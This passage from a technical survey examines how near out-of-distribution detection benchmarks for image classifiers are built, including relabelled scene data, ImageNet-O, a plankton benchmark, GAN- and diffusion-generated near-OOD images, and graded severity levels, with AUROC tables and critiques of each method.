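Attributes can capture differences between birds that path length in WordNet cannot. But somebody has to describe every species with the same list of attributes, and two species that differ only in a trait that isn't on the list would count as identical.

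### Scenes, objects and plausible answers

A published model's training set is already fixed, so the test set has to come from elsewhere. *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* takes a classifier trained on the 365 scene classes of Places365, intended for tagging social media pictures, and draws OOD images from ImageNet-1K. Labelling a photograph of an alp "mountain", or a mountain tent "campsite", is acceptable, although Places365 has no "alp" or "mountain tent" class. The researchers therefore counted ImageNet classes as in-distribution if they were close enough to a scene class.

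One of the two methods is automatic. It applies three cut-offs, called T40, T45 and T50, to the WordNet similarity score described earlier. These move 56, 90 and 140 ImageNet classes to the ID side, respectively, and give test sets of 21,000 to 26,000 images on each side.

In the manual way, the researchers judged each ImageNet class themselves and counted it as ID if it appeared in Places365 or showed an object typical of one of its scenes. A bed, for instance, suggests a bedroom. They also added SUN397, a second scene collection, and gave each of its classes a grade:

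- 0 for a class with the same label in Places365
- 1 for a class related in meaning to a Places365 class
- 2 for a class that usually contains features typical of a Places365 class
- 3 for everything else

One version, T1, includes grades 0 and 1 as ID, and the other, T2, also includes grade 2. Each version has roughly 75,000 ID images and roughly 75,000 OOD images.

Labelling classes by hand and labelling them with a WordNet cut-off give very different results. The researchers labelled 356 of the thousand ImageNet classes as in-distribution (ID) by hand, more than twice as many as the loosest WordNet cut-off did. Common WordNet measures don't capture the relation between a scene and the objects in it, so they can place "bed" and "bedroom" far apart.

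The best detector changed with the labels. OODL, in the last column, takes features from inside the network and trains a separate one-class classifier to draw a boundary around the familiar ones. The figures are AUROCs:

| OOD data | ImageNet classes counted as ID | Maximum softmax probability | Largest logit | OODL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House numbers | none used | 0.948 | 0.990 | 0.998 |
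| ImageNet without 32 shared classes | 0 | 0.644 | 0.698 | 0.713 |
| WordNet, T40 | 56 | 0.640 | 0.689 | 0.709 |
| WordNet, T45 | 90 | 0.634 | 0.681 | 0.702 |
| WordNet, T50 | 140 | 0.623 | 0.663 | 0.695 |
| Labelled by hand, T1 | 356 | 0.696 | 0.759 | 0.675 |
| Labelled by hand, T2 | 356 | 0.698 | 0.764 | 0.684 |

OODL had the highest AUROC in the first five rows, and the largest-logit detector had the highest in the last two. The researchers suspected that their own labels favoured detectors that use the classifier's outputs. The network tended to classify pets as "veterinarian's office", and anyone who accepts that answer as plausible rewards the network for a bias.

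A second possible reason is that SUN397 supplies about 63% of the ID images in T1 and none in the WordNet versions. These are ordinary scenes, many from classes the network knows well, so they probably raised the scores of detectors that use the network's outputs, regardless of any changes to the ImageNet labels. The benchmark changes the labels and the images at the same time, so its results can't separate the two effects.

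The WordNet rows point to a problem with the automatic labels. AUROC fell for all three detectors at every step as classes close to a scene in WordNet moved from the OOD side to the ID side. It should have risen if the network scored those classes as familiar, so closeness in WordNet apparently did not match what this network scored as familiar.

These test sets also aren't strictly near-OOD, because the ID side now contains the closest classes and the OOD side contains everything else, from fairly similar classes to unrelated ones. A single AUROC over this mixture doesn't measure how well a detector does on the similar classes alone.

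### Images that fooled a classifier

ImageNet-O consists of individually selected images instead of whole classes, and includes only those that a classifier confidently assigned to an ImageNet-1K class. This yields hard images without any measure of distance, but they may not be hard for other classifiers.

Suppose models A and B perform equally well, each wrongly accepting 200 of 1,000 OOD images, with 80 of these errors in common. If a test set is built from A's 200 errors, A accepts every image in it and B accepts 80, or 40%. Building the set from B's errors would reverse the result. The size of the bias depends on how many errors the models share. If they shared 180, B would accept 90% of the set. A model closely related to the one used for selection will therefore tend to look worse than a model of a different kind, even if both make the same number of errors on all 1,000 images.

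Selecting images by softmax confidence also biases comparisons between detectors. The selected images have a high maximum softmax probability, so a detector that uses this score starts at a disadvantage to one that measures distances between features. Selecting images with several different models, and leaving those models out of the comparison, would reduce the bias.

Srivastava, Jain and Thigle (2022), in *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O*, tested several networks on ImageNet-O, which has 2,000 images from 200 classes. The detection method ODIN reached its highest AUROC, 0.822, with ResNet-152. ResNeXt-101 did best when the task was to catch 95% of the OOD images, but it still flagged 76.9% of ordinary ImageNet images. These figures are optimistic because they tried ten or more settings of ODIN on ImageNet-O itself and reported the best.

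CLIP has since done better, reaching an AUROC of 0.922 in *ClusterMine* (2025). Some of the improvement may come from how the test set was selected, since CLIP learned from captions and is likely to make different errors from a classifier trained on ImageNet labels.

### Plankton, bubbles and power plants

People who work with a particular kind of image can also define nearness by what matters to them. Han, He and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, did this for the 92 classes of a plankton dataset from Daya Bay in southern China. Earlier plankton benchmarks had often taken their OOD images from datasets with very different imaging conditions, so a detector could succeed by recognising the conditions. In the new benchmark, the main OOD classes come from the same dataset as the training classes:

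- The 54 ID classes are common plankton that monitoring stations want to track. They include jellyfish, which can clog the cooling systems of power plants.
- The 26 near-OOD classes are related to the ID classes in form or ecology, but are rarer or less important to monitor. Some are larval stages.
- The 12 far-OOD classes are mostly bubbles, body fragments and drifting particles.

Seven unrelated datasets, including CIFAR-10, SVHN and MNIST, form a second far-OOD group.

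Han and colleagues tested 22 post hoc detectors on nine kinds of network. The AUROCs for some of them are below. ViM, the best overall, combines the classifier's logits with information from its features.

| Detector | Near-OOD plankton | Bubbles and particles | Unrelated datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViM | 0.963 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.934 | 0.967 | 1.000 |
| KNN | 0.949 | 0.952 | 0.981 |
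| Maximum softmax probability | 0.944 | 0.935 | 0.876 |
| Energy | 0.947 | 0.875 | 0.941 |
| GradNorm | 0.811 | 0.796 | 0.928 |

At a threshold that accepted 95% of the ID images, ViM still accepted 23.1% of the near-OOD plankton and 13.8% of the bubbles and particles, but almost none of the unrelated pictures.

For 16 of the 22 detectors, near-OOD plankton was easier to detect than bubbles and particles. Maximum softmax probability even did worse on pictures of digits and street scenes than on new plankton. This may be partly because Han and colleagues report each detector with whichever network gave it the best test result, and they chose separately for near-OOD and far-OOD. The energy scores, for example, come from two different kinds of network. Choosing networks by test result also makes all the figures somewhat optimistic. But the choice of network can't be the whole explanation, because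 GradNorm used the same kind in both tests and still did slightly worse on bubbles. Mahalanobis distance also used one kind of network throughout, but it did better on bubbles.

A more basic reason is that "near" here partly means rare or unimportant. A rare species belongs to the near-OOD group because it is plankton, even if it looks like nothing in the training set. Fish eggs count as far-OOD noise, although they are living things and may look more like plankton than a bubble does. The grouping is practical for an operator, who needs to know how often the system will mistake a bubble for a jellyfish, but it is a poor basis for claims about how detection changes with similarity.

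### What each method controls

The methods hold different things constant, so their results answer different questions:

| Method | What it controls | What it leaves uncontrolled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold out one class at a time | Source of the images; luck in the choice of class, through averaging | How close each class is to the others; the tested network is not the deployed one |
| Split superclasses or WordNet families | Source of the images; every near-OOD class has a relative in training | Whether relatives look alike; luck in a single random split |
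| Sort unseen classes by attributes | Similarity in the listed attributes | Differences that are not on the list |
| Relabel another dataset | The network, which needs no retraining; plausible answers count as correct | Source and style of the images; the judgment of whoever labels |
| Select images by model error | Difficulty for the selecting model | Difficulty for other models; the kind of difference |
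| Group classes by practical importance | Source of most images; relevance to one user | Similarity in appearance |

The source of the images matters most when testing whether a detector responds to a new class rather than a new collection. The crude pixel detector is good evidence for this, since it scored above 0.96 on four unrelated datasets but close to guessing on held-out classes. However, taking near-OOD images from the same source as the training data makes a comparison between near-OOD and far-OOD harder to interpret. In CIFAR-40 and ImageNet-200, only the near-OOD images share a source with the training data, so part of any difference between the two scores may come from the source rather than the distance in meaning. The plankton benchmark partly avoids this because its bubbles come from the same dataset as its plankton.

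All six methods depend on classes that somebody has already photographed and labelled. If no such class lies between two spider species, or between a plunger and a can opener, the methods cannot provide a test image that does.

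## How are near test sets generated?

When no photograph lies between two classes, researchers can make an image that does, either by altering ID photographs or by training a network to produce new images. Most of the studies described here generated images for training, to give a network examples of unfamiliar inputs. A few strange or mislabelled examples do little damage here, because researchers can then use real OOD data to check whether the training helped. Mukhoti and colleagues generated images for testing, as Long and colleagues later did with a synthetic dataset called Syn-IS. In testing, the detector's score comes from the generated images, so any flaw in them distorts the result.

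### Corrupting and shuffling photographs

A little blur leaves a dog recognisable, and enough blur leaves nothing to recognise. Techapanurak, Dang and Okatani (2021), in *Bridging In- and Out-of-distribution Samples for Their Better Discriminability*, used this gradual change to train networks. They took 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity, which makes 75 transformations. Their method has three steps:

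1. Train an ordinary classifier on clean ID images.
2. Apply each transformation i to the training images and record the classifier's accuracy on them, aᵢ.
3. Train a new network on a mixture of clean images and, about one time in five, corrupted ones. The target for a corrupted image is a soft label, with probability aᵢ for the true class and (1 − aᵢ)/(K − 1) for each of the other K − 1 classes.

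Suppose there are ten classes and the classifier gets 64% of the images right after a certain blur. The soft label is then 0.64 for the true class and 0.04 for each of the other nine. If accuracy falls to 10%, every class gets 0.10, and the network learns to treat the image as fully OOD. Techapanurak and colleagues chose transformations that spread the labels as evenly as possible between these extremes.

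A preliminary experiment supports the use of intermediate labels. Treating all corrupted CIFAR-100 images as OOD in training lowered accuracy on clean images from 79.2% to 76.6%. Treating them all as ordinary ID images also lowered accuracy. Apparently some of the images were still familiar and others were not. However, the soft labels are averages. A blur that hides a small bird may leave a truck easy to recognise, but both images get the same label.

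The trained networks detected unrelated data much better, but their results on near-OOD data were mixed. For a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, AUROC rose from 0.789 to 0.992 on SVHN but fell from 0.788 to 0.722 on CIFAR-10. AUROC on the other CIFAR dataset fell for both kinds of network tested, whether they were trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. FPR@95 improved from 57.2% to 51.7% for a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 but worsened from 77.6% to 85.6% for one trained on CIFAR-100. This is plausible, because training on corrupted pictures of dogs exposes the network to damaged images of dogs but not to wolves.

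Shuffling parts of an image removes the object but keeps its colours and textures. In *Towards Trustworthy Dataset Distillation*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2023) cut a photograph into six to eight patches and shuffle them, invert some of its colour channels (replacing each value v between 0 and 1 with 1 − v), blur it into a mosaic, or add speckle. They train networks on these altered images alongside ordinary ones, using Outlier Exposure to teach the networks to be unsure about the altered images.

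Ma and colleagues stress that the alteration must destroy the picture's meaning. Otherwise the altered image is still ID, and training the network to be unsure about it makes classification worse. Shuffling probably does this for most objects. Inversion often won't, since a frog is still recognisable in the wrong colours, and neither will mild speckle. In a test set, images that keep their meaning would be shifted ID images labelled as OOD.

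### Blending a cat and a truck

Averaging two photographs looks like another way to produce an image between them. If a pixel has a brightness of 200 in a photograph of a cat and 40 in a photograph of a truck, the average is 120. Averaging every pixel this way gives an image whose distance from each original is half the distance between them.

The blended image looks like two transparent pictures on top of each other. In an ordinary photograph, each pixel records light from the nearest solid surface in its direction, so a cat hides whatever part of a truck is behind it, but in the blend the truck shows through the cat's fur. A reflection in a shop window can look similar, but no camera would capture this image of a cat and a truck in a single exposure.

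Blending also lowers contrast. If two unrelated photographs have pixel values with the same standard deviation σ, their average has a standard deviation of σ/√2, or about 0.71σ. A detector could flag the blend for its low contrast alone, in which case a researcher would learn nothing about how it handles a photograph of a wolf.

The correct label is also unclear. Cats and trucks are both CIFAR-10 classes, so under the rule Bitterwolf and colleagues used in their audit, the blend contains two ID objects and is not OOD. Mixup, a training method that Techapanurak and colleagues describe, averages the labels as well as the images, so it would label this one half cat and half truck. That may help train a classifier, but the label describes a point between two familiar classes, and a near-OOD test needs a new class.

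### A generator with two extra losses

Mukhoti and colleagues start from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other. The generator G turns random numbers z into images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real training images, while G learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. This training alone would teach G to produce more ID images, so Mukhoti and colleagues add two terms to its loss, one for appearance and one for meaning.

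The appearance term is LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity. It passes two images through a pretrained network and compares their features layer by layer:

LPIPS(x₁, x₂) = Σₗ ‖fₗ(x₁) − fₗ(x₂)‖² / (Hₗ Wₗ)

Here fₗ(x) is the set of features in layer l, and Hₗ and Wₗ are that layer's height and width. Despite its name, LPIPS measures a difference, so a low value means the images look alike. Mukhoti and colleagues chose it because it is known to agree well with human judgment.

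The meaning term uses an ensemble of T classifiers with different architectures, all trained on the ID data. It is the mutual information (MI) between the prediction and the choice of classifier:

MI(x) = H(average of the T predictions) − average of the T values of H

H is the entropy of a set of class probabilities, −Σ p log p. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. Two classifiers and two classes are enough to show what MI measures:

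| Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | MI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat 100% | Cat 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat 50%, dog 50% | Cat 50%, dog 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Cat 100% | Dog 100% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

MI is high only when the classifiers' predictions conflict. Mukhoti and colleagues expect the predictions to agree for classes in the training data and differ for new ones, so they treat high MI as a sign of a new class.

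The generator minimises its total loss. It therefore lowers a term with a plus sign and raises a term with a minus sign. The weights λₚ and λₛ set the importance of appearance and meaning:

- Near-OOD: GAN loss + λₚ · LPIPS − λₛ · MI
- Shifted ID: GAN loss − λₚ · LPIPS + λₛ · MI

LPIPS has a plus sign because near-OOD images should look like the training data, and MI has a minus sign because the images should show something else. Both signs are reversed for shifted ID images.

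The near-OOD generator builds images from random numbers. Mukhoti and colleagues set λₚ to 1, trained generators with λₛ from 0.5 to 3 in steps of 0.25, and pooled the images. They then kept only images with MI between 0.1 and 0.5 for MNIST, 0.2 and 0.6 for CIFAR-10, and 0.4 and 0.8 for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The lower limit is meant to exclude images that still show an ID class, and the upper limit excludes those that no longer look like the training data.

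Pix2Pix, a GAN that takes a photograph and returns an altered version, generated the shifted ID images. Its discriminator compares the altered version with the original, so the GAN loss makes the two more similar, while the LPIPS term makes them less similar.

The MI term for shifted images doesn't use labels, so it is low whenever the classifiers agree, even on the wrong class. For example, it would be low for a picture of a dog that every classifier confidently calls a frog.

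### Detector scores on the generated images

The generated near-OOD images were harder to detect than those in most conventional test sets. These are AUROCs for maximum softmax probability on the smaller datasets, from the 2022 version of the paper. The far set is FashionMNIST for MNIST and SVHN for the other datasets.

| Training set | Network | Far set | Other CIFAR dataset | Generated near-OOD |
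| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | ResNet-18 | 0.991 | – | 0.728 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | 0.929 | 0.872 | 0.791 |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer (L-16) | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.862 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-121 | 0.831 | 0.791 | 0.605 |
| CIFAR-100 | Vision Transformer (L-16) | 0.943 | 0.940 | 0.802 |

For ImageNet, Mukhoti and colleagues compared the generated images with four existing sets. The deep ensemble in this table consists of five networks of the same kind and is scored by the entropy of their average prediction.

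| Network and detector | Textures | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-O | Species | Generated near-OOD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vision Transformer (L-16), maximum softmax probability | 0.958 | 0.933 | 0.907 | 0.641 | 0.826 |
| Vision Transformer (L-16), energy | 0.968 | 0.951 | 0.935 | 0.704 | 0.853 |
| Vision Transformer (L-16), ensemble | 0.992 | 0.986 | 0.958 | 0.773 | 0.886 |
| ResNet-50, maximum softmax probability | 0.614 | 0.582 | 0.528 | 0.513 | 0.534 |
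| ResNet-50, Mahalanobis distance | 0.543 | 0.554 | 0.501 | 0.503 | 0.511 |
| ResNet-50, ensemble | 0.683 | 0.674 | 0.625 | 0.598 | 0.601 |

Mukhoti and colleagues describe Species as the only conventional set that was harder than theirs, and its heavy contamination probably explains much of its difficulty. But in their own figures, ImageNet-O was also slightly harder than the generated set in 5 of the 32 combinations of network and detector, all with ResNets. Their ResNet-50 scores are also surprisingly low. Using the largest logit as the detector, they report an AUROC of only 0.674 on Textures, whereas Wang and colleagues obtained 0.751 with the same detector and a ResNet-50 on SSB-hard, which is deliberately difficult.

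Detectors ranked similarly on generated and conventional data. For each of the six ImageNet networks, the detectors ranked in the same order on all five test sets. Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that researchers might not need a separate OOD dataset to evaluate a detector. If they're right, someone whose unusual training set has no OOD benchmark could generate one.

The agreement is weaker between networks and on CIFAR. With maximum softmax probability, one Vision Transformer (B-16) beats another (L-32) on Species and OpenImage-O but loses to it on the generated images. A disagreement on near-OOD data is more serious. For a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis distance did much worse than maximum softmax probability on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.734 against 0.804, but the two scored almost the same on the generated set, at 0.624 and 0.621. Testing only on the generated set would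 have missed the trouble Mahalanobis distance had with real classes close to the training data.

Mukhoti and colleagues begin by criticising conventional test sets as arbitrary, yet they validate their own set by its agreement with those test sets. They acknowledge that this argument assumes that conventional benchmarks predict performance in real use.

They evaluated the shifted images by expected calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. For a Vision Transformer (B-16), the error was 3.6% on ordinary ImageNet images, 18.6% on the worst kind of corruption in ImageNet-C, and 26.2% on the generated shifted images. The networks were confident and often wrong, as one would expect from a loss that rewards agreement and does not use the label.

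These images may not all have kept their class. Mukhoti and colleagues report that an ensemble's predictions for shifted CIFAR-10 images broadly matched the original labels, but single networks had calibration errors of about 50% to 56% on the same set. If those networks were overconfident, as the ImageNet networks were, they labelled at most about half the images correctly, because confidence cannot exceed 100%. Either the images are very difficult to classify or many no longer show the original object, and people would have to look at them to find out which.

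### Training on images near the boundary

In the 2022 version, Mukhoti and colleagues also used their near-OOD images for training. They added one of three outlier sets to the training of CIFAR-100 networks and tested them on Tiny-ImageNet, which none of the networks had seen. With a ResNet-50, the generated images raised AUROC the most, from 0.795 without outliers to 0.844, even though they show nothing recognisable. The real photographs in SVHN and CIFAR-10 raised it to 0.800 and 0.831 respectively.

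GANs have since given way to diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used one to train a detector called SynOOD, which is based on CLIP. They generated the images as follows:

1. A language model that accepts images lists everything in an ImageNet photograph except the main object. For a panda, the list might include bamboo, a tourist and a railing.
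2. A diffusion model repaints the photograph with this list as its prompt. It starts from a partly noisy copy, so the result keeps much of the original's look.
3. A ResNet-50 classifies the new image, and Li and colleagues compute its energy score.
4. The gradient of that score indicates how to change the starting noise. They repeat the repainting and adjustment three times.

In their examples, lipsticks become flowers in the same setting, and an hourglass turns into sky, clouds and vines.

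The gradient's role is less clear than the steps suggest. Li and colleagues write that the process gradually moves the image away from its original subject. As printed, however, their loss is a constant minus the familiarity score, so reducing it makes the image more familiar to the ResNet-50. Both can be true if the prompt removes the panda while the gradient keeps the picture close to the training data. The constant, which they call the OOD threshold, has no effect on the gradient, so the formula doesn't stop an image at the boundary, and the process must rely on the small number of repetitions to do so.

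SynOOD builds on an earlier detector, NegLabel, which uses CLIP to compare an image with the ID class names and with about 11,000 other words, the negative labels. The familiarity score is the ID names' share of the total similarity. Li and colleagues matched each generated image to a negative label and then trained a small extra layer on CLIP's image features, along with the features of about half the negative labels. They used 50,000 generated images and as many real ones. On the ImageNet sets of OpenOOD, with ImageNet-O added to the near group, the results were:

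| Detector | Near-OOD, AUROC | Near-OOD, FPR@95 | Far-OOD, AUROC | Far-OOD, FPR@95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NegLabel | 0.755 | 74.7% | 0.943 | 25.7% |
| SynOOD | 0.776 | 71.7% | 0.962 | 17.1% |

SynOOD was meant to catch difficult inputs, but it lowered FPR@95 less on near-OOD data (3 percentage points) than on far-OOD data (almost 9). It still accepts more than seven in ten near-OOD images, and four methods that trained on all of ImageNet had higher near-OOD AUROCs, between 0.790 and 0.822. The GAN images produced a similar pattern, raising the ResNet-50's AUROC by 0.061 on SVHN and by 0.027 on CIFAR-10.

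The way Li and colleagues generated the images affected the results. They also tried an ordinary text-to-image model with the negative labels as prompts. The average AUROC over four other test sets, mostly scenes, plants and textures, was 0.942 for NegLabel, 0.950 with the text-to-image pictures and 0.970 with the repainted photographs. Keeping the original surroundings therefore seems to help.

Much of that gain came from Places, where AUROC rose from 0.916 to 0.974. If these are the contaminated scenes that Bitterwolf and colleagues audited, SynOOD must be flagging most of the ones that contain ID objects as OOD. Its training images keep the scene but remove the main object, which may make CLIP give less weight to small familiar objects in the background. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the user cares about the scene or the objects in it.

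### Are generated test sets valid?

A detector may flag the generated images in Mukhoti and colleagues' benchmark because of traces of the generation process, such as unnatural textures. If so, its score overstates how well it would do on real photographs of a new class. Mukhoti and colleagues measured the images' similarity to CIFAR-10 with a version of the Fréchet distance that was not used to train the generator. Their near-OOD images were much closer to CIFAR-10 than SVHN was, and slightly closer than CIFAR-100 was. This rules out a gross difference in appearance, but a detector may still respond to traces that barely change the distance.

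A more direct control would run the detectors on images from an ordinary GAN trained to produce the ID classes. A detector unaffected by traces of generation would score these images like real ones, with an AUROC near 0.5. Mukhoti and colleagues include such images in the distance comparison but report no detector scores for them.

The choice of ensemble could also bias the comparison, but in the opposite direction to the selection of ImageNet-O. The near-OOD generator searches for images on which the ensemble's classifiers disagree. Similar networks may also give uncertain predictions on these images, which would make the images easier for them to flag. On CIFAR, the ensemble consisted of the same six architectures that Mukhoti and colleagues later tested. On ImageNet, the architectures were different, although the ensemble included a ResNet-18 and the tested networks included a ResNet-50.

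The published scores don't show a consistent bias of this kind. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, moving from CIFAR-100 to the generated images lowered the AUROC of maximum softmax probability by 0.08 for DenseNet-121, which was in the ensemble, and by 0.12 for the Vision Transformer in the table above, which was not. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, DenseNet-121 had the larger drop, 0.19 compared with 0.14. The transformers had also trained on ImageNet-21K, which may have prepared them better for real objects than for unreal ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of being in the ensemble. Generating a second set with an ensemble of transformers would test for the bias properly.

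Deep ensembles were the best detector on the generated ImageNet images for every network. Those images may favor deep ensembles in particular, because their detection score, the entropy of the average prediction, is the first term of MI. But deep ensembles were also the best on the four conventional sets, which the generator did not influence.

Some generated images may still show an ID class. To check for this, Mukhoti and colleagues tested a separately trained ensemble on CIFAR-10 images, and it mostly failed to assign the near-OOD images to the class they came from. But the new ensemble used the same architectures as the old one. Disagreement among classifiers also doesn't prove that an object is absent, because a small change to the pixels can mislead several networks while a person still sees a dog.

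The contamination formula gives a rough upper limit on how many of the generated images can score like ordinary ID images. The best detector reached an AUROC of 0.886 on the generated ImageNet images, so the limit there is about 23%. On the generated MNIST images, the best AUROC was 0.73, so more than half of them could score like ordinary digits.

Repainted photographs would carry the same risk if used for testing. Li and colleagues ask the language model to leave the main object off its list, but they don't describe checking the listed objects against the thousand ImageNet classes. A cheeseburger often sits on a plate, for example, so the list could include "plate", which is also an ImageNet class.

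The near-OOD images also don't look like real photographs. Mukhoti and colleagues found that they contain patches of the original class in an odd order, which makes the object unrecognisable. They argue that an OOD image need not show a real object as long as it looks like the training data and means something different, citing the similar rankings as support. This is reasonable for a general comparison of detectors, but less convincing for someone who wants to know whether a dog classifier will accept a wolf, because a wolf's parts are in their normal order, unlike those in the generated images.

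The description could also apply to the shuffled photographs of Ma and colleagues, which require no generator or ensemble. If detectors ranked the same on shuffled ImageNet photographs as on the GAN's images, the GAN would add little. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest text-to-image models as a next step, with the desired OOD properties specified in the prompt. A researcher could prompt such a model for a wolf, but someone would still have to check that the image didn't show a dog.

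## How does detection change as distance grows step by step?

A near-OOD test set, whether its images are photographed or generated, gives a single score. That score can't show whether a detector improves gradually as inputs become less familiar or works well on all but the inputs closest to the training data. Some benchmarks therefore sort OOD images into levels and report detection at each one. The curve depends heavily on how the levels are defined, which can be by class names, the tested classifier's confidence, or distances measured by another model.

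### Ten groups of CIFAR-100 classes

The simplest way to define levels of distance is by class name. In *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration*, Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021) compared the names of the CIFAR-100 classes with those of the CIFAR-10 classes. They represented each name by a word vector and took the inner product of every pair, which tends to be larger for related words. They kept only the highest value for each CIFAR-100 class, so "pickup truck" counts as close because of "truck", even though it is unrelated to "frog". They then ranked the classes by this value and divided them into ten groups of ten, called CIFAR-100 Splits.

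The classifier was an ordinary Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. One of their familiarity scores is the gap between an image's largest logit and its average logit:

u = max fᵢ − (1/K) Σ fᵢ

A large u means the network strongly prefers one of the K classes. Tian and colleagues relate u to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from an equal split between all classes. The divergence equals ln Σ exp(fᵢ) − (1/K) Σ fᵢ − ln K. Its first term lies between max fᵢ and max fᵢ + ln K, so the divergence lies between u − ln K and u. With ten classes, ln K is about 2.3.

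The AUROCs below are averages over five training runs. Level 1 is closest to CIFAR-10.

| Level | Some of the classes | Average similarity | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Pickup truck, bus, cattle | 25.0 | 0.840 |
| 2 | Bear, rabbit, orchid | 22.0 | 0.885 |
| 3 | Lion, bicycle, mountain | 20.2 | 0.885 |
| 4 | Wolf, shark, road | 17.8 | 0.886 |
| 5 | Tiger, rocket, girl | 16.3 | 0.875 |
| 6 | Chimpanzee, cup, oak | 14.6 | 0.891 |
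| 7 | Fox, castle, bed | 12.7 | 0.892 |
| 8 | Streetcar, keyboard, rose | 10.2 | 0.890 |
| 9 | Apple, table, skyscraper | 9.0 | 0.911 |
| 10 | Sunflower, lamp, cloud | 7.5 | 0.923 |

Detection improves with distance, but not steadily. More than half of the rise in AUROC comes between the first two levels. From level 2 to level 8 the AUROC hardly changes, although the average similarity falls by more than half. The FPR@95 is still 36.6% at level 10, down from 53.2% at level 1.

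The flat stretch may reflect the word vectors more than the detector. The vectors place foxes in the same group as castles and beds, five levels farther out than orchids, although CIFAR-10 contains dogs and no flowers. Streetcars look like trucks but are at level 8. Level 9 includes rays, which are fish, but "ray" also means a beam of light. With only ten classes in a group, a few misplaced ones can flatten the curve.

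For changes in appearance, Tian and colleagues used CIFAR-10-C, which contains CIFAR-10 test images corrupted at five levels of severity. They counted the corrupted images as OOD and scored them with the same network:

| Corruption | 1 (mildest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motion blur | 0.607 | 0.684 | 0.743 | 0.743 | 0.787 |
| Zoom blur | 0.646 | 0.709 | 0.773 | 0.819 | 0.866 |
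| Shot noise | 0.651 | 0.726 | 0.831 | 0.856 | 0.890 |

These curves are smoother and start much lower. A rising curve is also harder to interpret here because the images are shifted ID, which the detector should accept under full-spectrum detection. The network labelled 69.8% of the corrupted images correctly, compared with 96.2% of the clean ones, so flagging every corrupted image would reject many correct answers. Accuracy at each severity would show whether the AUROC rises where the classifier starts to fail, but only the overall figure is reported.

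Tian and colleagues also tried to separate shifts in style from shifts in meaning within the score. The quantity u is the length of the feature vector multiplied by a term that depends on its direction. In their theory, length should respond to style and direction to meaning. In the ordinary network, direction responded more than length to both kinds of shift. From the mildest to the most severe motion blur, the AUROC rose from 0.610 to 0.814 for the direction term and from 0.587 to 0.727 for length. Length became the better score for blur only after they added two learned scaling terms to the network. They acknowledge that the two shifts nearly always occur together in images, since noise also makes the class harder to recognise.

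### Levels that depend on the classifier

A foxes-and-castles problem can't arise if the levels come from the classifier under test. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, built a separate benchmark for every combination of a classifier and a detector. For ImageNet-1K classifiers, the OOD classes come from ImageNet-21K:

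1. Average the detector's familiarity score over 150 images of each OOD class. This average is the severity of the class.
2. Sort the classes from lowest to highest severity.
3. Slide a window of 1,000 classes along the ranking, one class at a time. Each position of the window gives a group.
4. Take the groups at the 0th, 10th, 20th and so on up to the 100th percentile. These are severity levels 0 to 10.
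5. Measure AUROC at each level on 50 other images of each class.

High severity corresponds to near-OOD, so the scale runs in the opposite direction to CIFAR-100 Splits.

Before ranking the classes, Galil and colleagues removed parents and subclasses of ImageNet-1K classes, near-duplicates, and objects that usually appear with an ID object, as a pool table does with a pool ball. They kept lookalikes that an expert could tell apart, such as the viceroy butterfly, which closely resembles the monarch, an ImageNet-1K class. Every classifier they studied labelled more than half of the viceroys "monarch".

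A small invented example shows how the levels work. Suppose there are six OOD classes and the window holds two. Classifiers A and B give the classes these average confidences:

| OOD class | Classifier A | Classifier B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gasket | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Sunflower | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Giraffe | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Fur seal | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Cue ball | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Viceroy | 0.85 | 0.90 |

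The window has five positions, so the first, third and fifth give the lowest, middle and highest levels:

| Level | Classes for A | Classes for B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest | Gasket, sunflower | Cue ball, giraffe |
| Middle | Giraffe, fur seal | Gasket, sunflower |
| Highest | Cue ball, viceroy | Fur seal, viceroy |

Cue balls are among the hardest classes for A and the easiest for B, perhaps because only A confuses them with ping-pong balls. Viceroys are hard for both. In the real results, most OOD classes similarly appeared at each of the eleven levels for at least one classifier, while a few, including the viceroy, were at level 10 for most or all classifiers.

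Galil and colleagues ran the procedure on 525 published classifiers, using maximum softmax probability as the detector. AUROC fell as severity rose for all of them and was close to chance at level 10. This fall is expected, because the levels are sorted by the same score that the detector uses. The benchmark is useful for measuring how poor detection is on the hardest thousand classes and for comparing classifiers.

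The best classifier at every level was a Vision Transformer, ViT-L/32-384. Knowledge distillation, which trains a network to imitate another network's outputs, helped more than the other training methods at most levels above 3. At levels 0 to 3, pretraining on ImageNet-21K helped more. However, the OOD classes also come from ImageNet-21K, so the pretrained networks had already learned many of them as labeled classes. Their scores are therefore a poor guide to how they would handle a class that is new to them.

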